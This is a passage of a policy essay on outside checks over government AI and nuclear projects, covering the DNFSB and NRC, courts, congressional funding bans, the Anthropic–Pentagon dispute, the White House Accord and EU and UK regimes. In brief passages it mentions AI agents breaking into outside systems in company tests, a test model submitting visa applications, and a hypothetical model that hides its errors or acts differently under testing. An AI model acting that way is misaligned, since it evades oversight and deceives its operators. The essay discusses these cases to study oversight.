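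The result was Integrated Safety Management, under which people define a job, analyse its hazards, set controls, work within those controls and learn from what happens. About ten years later, in a reply to another recommendation, the department promised to "re-confirm" this system as the foundation of its approach to safety (quoted in Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2006). The board closed 95-2 that November, after the department had issued a new manual. The board had therefore changed how people worked at sites across the country without the power to give orders. But this took 11 years and several cooperative Secretaries, and adopting a safety system does not prove that accidents became rarer.

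The board was less successful at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the department handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The department rejected the board's Recommendation 2019-2, which concerned the danger to workers there from a severe accident, such as a fire after an earthquake. The board then used its power to require reports and asked for a yearly account of safety improvements at the site. The department missed the April 2026 deadline for one of these reports.

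### The dispute over access

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which limited its dealings with the board. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reports that the order barred inspectors from some facilities and allowed department staff to talk to the board only after headquarters had told them what to say. The order also defined "public health and safety" as the safety of people outside the site boundary. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2018) objected that this definition would exclude the workers inside, who are closest to the danger.

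Congress sided with the board in December 2019. It replaced the board's right to "ready access" with the stronger wording now in the law and limited the grounds for refusing access. The department replaced its order in June 2020. That October, GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) concluded that parts of the original order had been inconsistent with the law even before Congress changed the law. The board and the department later signed an agreement on access, as Congress had directed.

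The dispute resumed in 2026. In a memorandum sent on 10 March, two senior officials, one of them Sosson, told staff in the department's field offices not to give the board draft safety standards, and to refer to headquarters any request they thought might exceed the board's powers. The officials argued that the board's staff had sometimes asked for more than the law allowed, and that the department had to protect the confidential deliberations of the President and the Secretary.

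They were right that the board only advises, but their case on access to information is much weaker, because the law lets the board decide what it needs. In a letter to the Secretary, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) also noted that Congress had barred it from publishing "deliberative process information" received from the department. That rule would make little sense if the department could withhold such information from the board.

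The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no refusals in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, the department explicitly refused eight of the board's requests, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its access problems were the most significant in its history. The board could not review electrical testers at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. The department also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from its basic nuclear safety rules. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the information denied to the board about the Nevada nuclear site included schedules of highly hazardous activities.

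A legal right to information is much less useful when the sponsor can ignore it without consequence. The board had asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to explain the refusals by 30 May, and the law required him to report back, but he had not replied by 10 July. The board could try a subpoena, but only its chairman or a member chosen by the chairman may sign one, and a judge might be reluctant to settle a dispute between two parts of the executive branch.

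The department was rewriting its safety rules at the same time. Members of the Senate Appropriations Committee were concerned that the changes made under Project Velocity would eliminate standardised reporting of accidents and injuries. If they are right, the board will lose another way to find out what has gone wrong.

### A board without a quorum

The board needs three members for a quorum and has not had one since January 2025. It had two members that August, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Thomas Summers left in October, leaving only Patricia Lee (American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025)). She was still the only member in August 2026, according to a Seattle Times report quoted in SRS Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026). In November the Arms Control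 Association said the White House had not nominated enough people to fill the seats, so the board almost certainly still has no quorum.

GAO had warned that after a year without a quorum the board would "essentially be able to offer only nonbinding advice", as The Spokesman-Review reported. The Secretary was always free to reject a formal recommendation, but he had to publish his reasons and send them to Congress. He can set aside an ordinary letter of advice without doing either. Before he left, Summers authorised senior staff to keep issuing reporting requirements, and the inspectors are still at work and can still identify real hazards. SRS Watch, a local campaign group, says the board had warned about problems with fire suppression at the Savannah River National Laboratory before a fire there released radioactive material on 28 October 2026.

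Congress had tried to prevent long vacancies. Within 180 days of the end of a member's term, the President must nominate someone or explain to the Senate Armed Services Committee why he has not. After that he must give the committee another explanation every 90 days, so he can comply indefinitely without nominating anyone. A member whose term has ended may stay on if the board would otherwise lose its quorum. The board had lost its quorum before Summers's term ended, so the exception apparently did not cover him.

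### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC has much stronger legal authority. Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without its licence, which it can refuse, restrict or suspend. In 2022 it refused an application from the reactor company Oklo because the company had not supplied enough safety information. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

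The White House and the Senate refilled seats on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) while the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) was losing members. In December 2025 the Senate confirmed a fifth commissioner, which brought the NRC back to full strength (Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Commission Gains Fifth Member With Weaver Confirmation* (2025)). Incentives may partly explain the difference. A President who wants new reactors needs commissioners to license them, whereas vacancies on the DNFSB, which can only object, don't hold up a President who wants more weapons. Requiring a quorum of the reviewing body to approve AI training runs would likewise give a President a reason to keep its seats filled.

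A regulator with strong powers can still have weak rules. The NRC is revising 47 regulations under a presidential order, and it plans to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", according to a September letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Weaker rules would make the same licence easier to get.

The Energy Department regulates most nuclear weapons sites itself, without NRC licences. It can also authorise some new reactors without the NRC, and has chosen Oklo for a programme that does this. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that the department had overhauled its nuclear safety directives to speed up new reactors. The department showed the new rules to the companies that would have to follow them, but published them only after his report.

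Government-owned facilities can need a licence. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority needs NRC licences for its reactors, just as a private company would. Congress also gave the NRC power to license a Department of Energy plant at Savannah River that was meant to turn plutonium from weapons into reactor fuel. The department cancelled the plant in 2018, before it opened, but Congress had shown that it could make a government department get an outside regulator's permission, even at a weapons site.

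### Where the nuclear bodies could reach AI

Both bodies deal with nuclear safety, so they can examine an AI system only where it affects a nuclear facility. The part of the Genesis Mission closest to their work is safety paperwork. Every hazardous nuclear facility has a "safety basis", the set of hazard analyses and controls that it must follow. The department wants language models and AI agents to read the requirements, "automate safety analyses and documentation" and write plans for hazardous work, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). Its plan also calls for tests of the AI's output and complete audit logs. A related project would use AI to steer experiments at nuclear research facilities as they run, and a person would have to approve the next step at certain points.

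Suppose a language model drafts the safety analysis for a plutonium workshop and copies the plutonium limit for one container from a document about a different container. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction. An engineer who checks 50 drafts a week might miss the mistake. The DNFSB could ask how the laboratory had checked the draft and recommend that a person recalculate every limit. It can also review the department's safety standards, so it could propose a rule for AI tools at all defence nuclear facilities.

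The board could not ask whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The department's March memorandum stated that the board has no authority over non-nuclear activities, and the law supports the department on that point. If Los Alamos trained a dangerous model in an ordinary computer building, the board would have no authority to intervene unless the model threatened a nearby nuclear facility. The law also excludes the safety of nuclear weapons themselves from the board's authority, which would probably rule out a review of AI that designs weapon parts.

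Even the narrow kind of review has become harder, because the department has excluded the board's staff from the regular meetings in Nevada where officials and the site's contractor discuss the safety basis. Engineers might well raise a problem with an AI-written analysis at those meetings.

The NRC will also receive documents drafted with AI. By April 2026 the department had shown that an AI tool from the company Everstar could draft a chapter of an NRC licence application. The NRC can reject a bad analysis no matter who or what wrote it. This protects the public from a badly designed reactor, but the NRC would not be reviewing the AI model.

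### What courts could do

Courts have stopped government projects before. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a halt to the almost completed Tellico Dam because the dam threatened an endangered fish and the Endangered Species Act required the halt. No comparable law forbids a government laboratory from training a dangerous model, so a judge convinced of the danger might still have no legal basis to stop the training.

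A plaintiff would also need standing, the right to bring the case. This requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A future injury usually has to be imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a secret surveillance programme. They lost because they could not prove that the government would intercept their own communications. Opponents of a secret AI project would have the same difficulty, and would also struggle to show that a small risk of catastrophe for everyone is an imminent injury to them.

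Neighbours of a project may find it easier to sue if they point to an ordinary harm. In 1978 the Supreme Court allowed people living near two planned nuclear plants to challenge a law on accident compensation, partly because the plants would warm the local lakes and release small amounts of radiation. People living beside a government data centre could perhaps cite noise or generator fumes.

If a case did go ahead, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from an accident on a government project. An Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force keep the report secret without any judge having read it, so the courts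 could not tell whether it protected a secret or hid a mistake. When the report became public decades later, it contained no details of the secret equipment, but it did show that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields meant to prevent engine fires.

Section 7 of the Genesis order rules out suits under the order itself, but federal law generally still lets people sue when an agency harms them by breaking an Act of Congress. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), however, the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency only to take a specific action that the law requires, not to do its job better. A court would therefore have very little to enforce if a statute told the Energy Secretary to "promote AI safety," and much more if it forbade a training run until a named reviewer had signed a certificate.

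Environmental law works a little like this. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must study the significant environmental effects of a major project before going ahead. It may then proceed even if the effects are bad, but a judge can make it wait until it has done the study properly. In 1985 a federal judge blocked the Army from building a laboratory in Utah for testing biological aerosols because its assessment was inadequate. In 2024 another judge found that the Energy Department had violated the act in planning to make plutonium weapon cores at two sites. In a settlement, the department agreed to keep nuclear material out of the new Savannah River plant until it had finished a nationwide study.

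The law could thus delay a government AI data centre over its water and electricity use, but it is unlikely to cover the behaviour of the model inside. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the Act covers only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment, and in 2025 it told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental studies. Secrecy can also prevent judicial review. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store nuclear weapons at a base, so the Court decided that judges could not examine whether it had complied with the Act.

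### What Congress could do with money

Congress doesn't need standing, can see secret programmes, and can stop one by forbidding agencies to spend money on it. In 1996 it blocked a planned reorganisation of the Energy Department's national security work with a clause still recorded in the U.S. Code: "None of the funds appropriated by this or any other Act may be used" to carry it out. Congress could use the same wording to block any training run that an independent reviewer had not approved. The President could veto the bill, but Congress usually puts such clauses in large spending bills that he needs.

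In 2003 Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. The law allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, under terms in a classified annex, and journalists later reported that parts of the programme had moved to the NSA. A funding ban on an AI project would have to specify the kind of work it forbids rather than just the project, since agencies can easily rename a project or move it to another office.

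A general shortage of money can make a project more dangerous. When funding lapsed in fiscal year 2026, the Energy Department sent home most federal employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons programme. Its contractors continued nuclear operations, according to a letter from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) to the Energy Secretary. Field offices had to decide which of the officials who check the contractors' work would keep working. The Board continued its own inspections.

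The Genesis Mission also has resources that Congress did not provide. A laboratory might be able to train a model with computing donated by the Mission's partners after its federal grant had ended, but it would still need federal money to pay its scientists and run its buildings. A ban on federal spending that covered those costs would be much harder to avoid than one that only stopped the department from buying computing time.

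## Companies and hired auditors as a check on the state

A company that sells a model to the government may find a fault in the model before any official does, and can decline to sell it. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes, and the government tried to bar the company from federal work. Later that year the White House persuaded six companies to hire outside auditors, who might provide another check on government projects.

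### Limits on use and safety reviews

A contractual limit bars the customer from using a model for certain purposes. Unlike a safety review, it does not require anyone to examine the model. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon could have used a model that was dangerously unreliable at cyber operations without breaking those terms.

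The limits were also hard to enforce. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic could not see what officials typed into it. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from an insider or the press.

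The Pentagon and the cloud companies that hosted Claude, not Anthropic, ran the final tests on each new model before officials approved it for use. A safety reviewer would have needed both Anthropic's knowledge of how it had trained the model and the Pentagon's knowledge of what the model was for.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon got on well at first. Officials gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

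Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, in emails that he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Testers could check the claim about weapons, but the surveillance argument was partly about law and politics, where an AI company has no special expertise. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

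Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act against it unless it agreed by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

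Congress created supply chain risk designations to keep saboteurs out of government systems. No American company had received one before Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war and had become hostile in the press. Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

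Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. One law covers the Pentagon's national security systems and defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary". The other applies across the government and covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

Lin heard the case under the first law. She blocked the designation and the President's ban in March, and in August she ruled them unlawful, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that Michael insisted Anthropic was still a designated risk after the ruling. The designation under the second law was still in force,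 because the federal appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend it in April.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

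Lin had considered what appear to be some of the same incidents and found little of significance in them. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the appeals court. Whitford (2026) reported that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

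Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court on 13 October. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) had said that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling too. So in early December the Pentagon could apparently keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Other agencies could still use Claude, and contractors could use it in unrelated work. MeriTalk had described much the same split in April.

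The appeals court treated restrictions built into a model as evidence of a supply-chain risk, though none of the judges had to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon. The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the definition of such a risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous tasks must now consider whether the Pentagon will exclude it for doing so.

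### Who should decide what the military may do with a model

Thayer (2026) argues the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. He adds that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own rules, officers would have to work out mid-operation which company's rules applied to which tool. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception.

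Anthropic's best argument is that a maker knows how its product fails. A manufacturer that knows its engine stalls at high altitude should not have to sell it for high-altitude flight, even to an elected government. Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models and were not "second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. If he was right about the weapons, the restriction protected soldiers as well as civilians.

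Both arguments can be right. The government's argument supports its freedom to buy from another company, which Anthropic never contested, and Anthropic's supports its freedom to refuse a sale, which need not give it any say over what the military does with other companies' models. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so the two sides were arguing mostly about who decides. Nguyen writes that nobody has settled whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits, and Horowitz asks how the country gains if it loses one of its leading AI companies.

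The refusal achieved little as a safety check. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, so the military could still get a frontier model. A company's refusal can stop a project only if nobody else can supply what the project needs.

Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon contract. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Another developer with similar doubts about a military use may decide to keep quiet, especially if it thinks a competitor will take the contract anyway.

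### What a developer can do about a fault

In a June memorandum, President Trump told agencies to stop suppliers from disabling or altering military systems without approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* calls this the most striking provision. The provision would have changed little for Claude Gov, because Anthropic already had no technical means of altering or shutting down a deployed model. It matters more when a company runs the model on its own servers or has a contract that lets it suspend the service.

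Suppose an intelligence agency has used a model since January, and in August the developer discovers that the model sometimes conceals its own errors. Under an older contract, the company might have been able to suspend the model while it looked for a solution. Under the new policy, the company can warn the agency and offer a replacement, but the agency decides whether to keep using the model in the meantime. A replacement could take a while because Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software. It would have to train a new one, which the customer would then have to test.

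The White House memorandum sets no deadline for answering such a warning and does not require the agency to pass it on to anyone. A company that withdrew its models anyway would risk its contracts, since agencies must stop doing business with suppliers that show a "pattern of conduct" against the policy, a phrase Crowell & Moring highlights. One withdrawal might not count as a pattern, but the risk would probably deter a cautious company.

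The memorandum also directs agencies to bring in models from several companies, which would make it easier to stop using a faulty one. Contracts could go further without giving suppliers a veto, for example by requiring an agency to answer a safety warning in writing within three days and to tell its inspector general if it keeps using the model.

### The White House Accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei went to the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed it too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company should have for its frontier models:

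1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

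The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized self-regulation. The text allows for later laws, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met administration officials. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on boards is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force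 sets deadline for external auditor*.

Companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to check. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline in December and January before anyone outside it had examined a model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, organized the 3 December meeting. At first he did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are its three vice chairs.

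The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force has asked the President's science advisers for a report on cyber risks, biological risks and "model control and accountability". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord.

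Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force's leaders have told companies they will not tolerate late reports. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

This system could help with government projects. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and the Pentagon's AI office is part of Michael's organisation, so a warning about a commercial model could quickly reach officials who use a version of it. But both men want their agencies to adopt AI fast, and Michael wrote the memo that called Anthropic hostile. A company may hesitate to report an embarrassing fault to an official who could use the report against it in the next contract negotiation.

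Warnings also seem to go in only one direction. If an AI agent at a national laboratory broke into an outside computer system, as agents did in companies' own tests, the task force's announced plans would not require the laboratory to report it.

### Whether the accord reaches government work

All four layers of the accord are duties for companies, so they apply to government work only where a company that signed the accord trains or runs the model.

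| Model | Does the accord cover the builder? | What the auditor could probably see |
|---|---|---|
| A company's commercial model | Yes | Whatever the company agrees to show |
| A government version that the company is still training | Probably, since the accord covers training | Training records and test results, if the auditor has any clearance needed |
| A copy on a classified government network | Yes, but not the agency that uses it | Very little about how the agency uses it |
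| A model that a national laboratory trains itself | No | Nothing |

The published commitments do not give auditors the right to see classified versions or uses of models. Even an auditor with a security clearance might find little at the company. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, so an auditor who relied on Anthropic's records could not see them either. The Pentagon would have to give the auditor access to its own logs, which it has not promised to do.

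The companies hire the auditors, so they presumably choose and pay them too. The White House does not appear to have published a list of approved auditors or a standard for their independence. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The board committee may offset this a little if it picks the auditor and hears the findings first, instead of the chief executive. But directors also have a duty to shareholders, who benefit when the company keeps a large government customer.

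No agency appears to have accepted a matching duty. The Energy Department could apply the same four layers to the Genesis Mission, and its model consortium's safety and evaluation teams already resemble the first two. It would still have to hire an outside evaluator for its models. It would also need a substitute for the board committee, because Congress is the only body above the Energy Secretary that is independent of the programme.

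The auditors may still help the government indirectly. Government versions of a model often share much of their training with the commercial one, so a fault an auditor finds in one may well exist in the other. But under the accord the auditor reports to the company's board, so the Pentagon might never hear of the fault. An agency could fix this by asking for the auditor's full report before it buys a model. It would still have to run its own tests to find out what changed when the company loosened the safeguards for government use.

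## State AI programmes in Europe, the United Kingdom and China

Companies that signed the White House Accord can withdraw from it, but in the European Union the AI Act of 2024 imposes comparable duties by law on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act can also bind governments, because its definition of a provider includes a "public authority, agency or other body", as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The French state would have to follow the same rules as OpenAI if it put a frontier model on the market, but not if it built a system only for its army. The law is unclear about a system kept inside a government laboratory.

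### What the AI Act leaves out

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, excludes AI systems that anyone sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. Lawmakers amended the article in July 2026, but they did so in a law meant to simplify the Act, so they are unlikely to have extended it to military AI.

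artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the lawmakers' reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law already governs defence. International law limits what an army may attack, but it does not require anyone to find out whether a model deceives its operators. That job falls to each member state, if anyone does it.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A company that sells the same model to banks and to the German army must still meet the Act's requirements for the commercial model. The army may benefit from any faults the company finds, but the Act does not cover the army's use of its copy. Police work counts as public security and stays under the Act, but Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national and public security are difficult to tell apart. It also warns that the exclusion conflicts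 with earlier rulings of the EU's highest court. In 2020 that court held that a government could not avoid EU privacy law merely by invoking national security when it made telephone companies hand over data. A similar ruling on AI could bring some contractors back under the Act.

The Act also excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. But it covers anyone who puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a developer might come under the Act even if it never releases the system. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the most plausible reading exempts an in-house system only if its sole purpose is scientific research, but he calls the question open.

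Even on his reading, most of a European Genesis Mission would be exempt. A fusion model that only physicists use, for example, serves only science. The exemption might lapse if the laboratory also used an agent built on that model for hiring.

Developers that plan to put one of the most capable models on the market must assess and reduce serious risks during development. Those that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to continue development only if they judge those risks acceptable. A state laboratory that plans to publish its model may therefore have more safety obligations during development than one that plans to keep its model secret.

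### Models and computing centres that the Union pays for

In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The Italian company Domyn leads the project, and the Commission says the model is "designed to perform at the forefront of global AI capabilities" (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The competition called for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The Commission named no safety reviewer when it announced the winner. To be useful, a safety review has to happen before the consortium publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

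The Commission itself would conduct the review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) confirms that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, which it does through its AI Office. The Act does not exempt models that the Commission has helped to fund.

How closely the Office must examine a model depends partly on how much computation its training used. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model that used all 400 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, well above the threshold. But EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026), the EU's supercomputing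 body, encouraged entrants to use "mixture of experts" designs, in which only part of the model works on each token. If a tenth of the parameters were active, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it would be imposing the strictest duties on a project it had chosen as a showpiece.

On paper, the AI Office has strong powers that CAISI lacks. It can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions (European Commission's *European AI Office*). The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026 (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

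The AI Office's staffing is less impressive. Forty of its 140 staff worked on AI safety when Virkkunen gave that answer. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the post of AI safety head was vacant from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025.

Independence is the weakest point. The Office also has a duty to promote AI, and one of its six units supports and funds AI research, according to EUbusiness. Virkkunen, who answers questions about the Office's enforcement powers, also presented EUROPA as proof that Europe can "match the best". An official who found a dangerous capability in EUROPA's model would be reporting it to the people who had chosen the project. The Atomic Energy Commission put its regulators in much the same position.

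The EU has a more independent supervisor for the AI systems that its own institutions use. The Act assigns these to the European Data Protection Supervisor, whom the Parliament and the Council jointly appoint for five years. Only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss the Supervisor, and only for serious misconduct or unfitness. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, probably no safety reviewer inside the American executive branch has similar protection from dismissal. But the Supervisor's expertise is mainly in privacy, and the Commission remains responsible for the underlying model. If Commission staff used an assistant built on EUROPA's model, the Supervisor could examine the assistant while the Commission supervised the model inside it.

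The Union is also paying for computing power. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the Commission has offered €10 billion towards seven data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened. Companies will lead the projects. The Act's model rules apply to whoever puts a model on the market, not to the owner of the chips, so a research group could train a model in one of these centres and keep it for scientific use without the AI Office having a clear right to examine it. The Commission could use its funding contracts to close that gap, giving chips only to projects that accept an outside review.

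On 2 December 2026, the Commission and the governments of Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced a joint research laboratory with public computing power and private investment (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the opening in the second quarter of 2027. If the laboratory markets a frontier model, the Commission will supervise a project that it helped to found.

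### The British institute and the Ministry of Defence

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British AI industry. In 2025 the government announced a Sovereign AI unit in the same department, with up to £500 million to support British AI. No statute protects the institute, and in February 2025 the minister changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and shifted its emphasis towards security threats without needing a vote in Parliament.

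Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily, and developers have let it test models with safeguards switched off. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed memoranda of understanding with the government in 2025. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Without such a law, the institute cannot order a company to delay a release.

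The institute does not appear to have published a test of any British military or intelligence system. The government said in 2025 that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, to assess the risks of frontier AI. This lets military scientists draw on the institute's knowledge without giving the institute a right to inspect what they build.

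In the UK, most review of defence AI takes place inside the Ministry of Defence. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and requires more senior approval as the ethical risk rises. Military lawyers check whether new weapons comply with international law. The ministry also has an AI ethics panel that includes outside experts, but the panel only advises. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the ministry to widen the panel's remit and publish more about its work.

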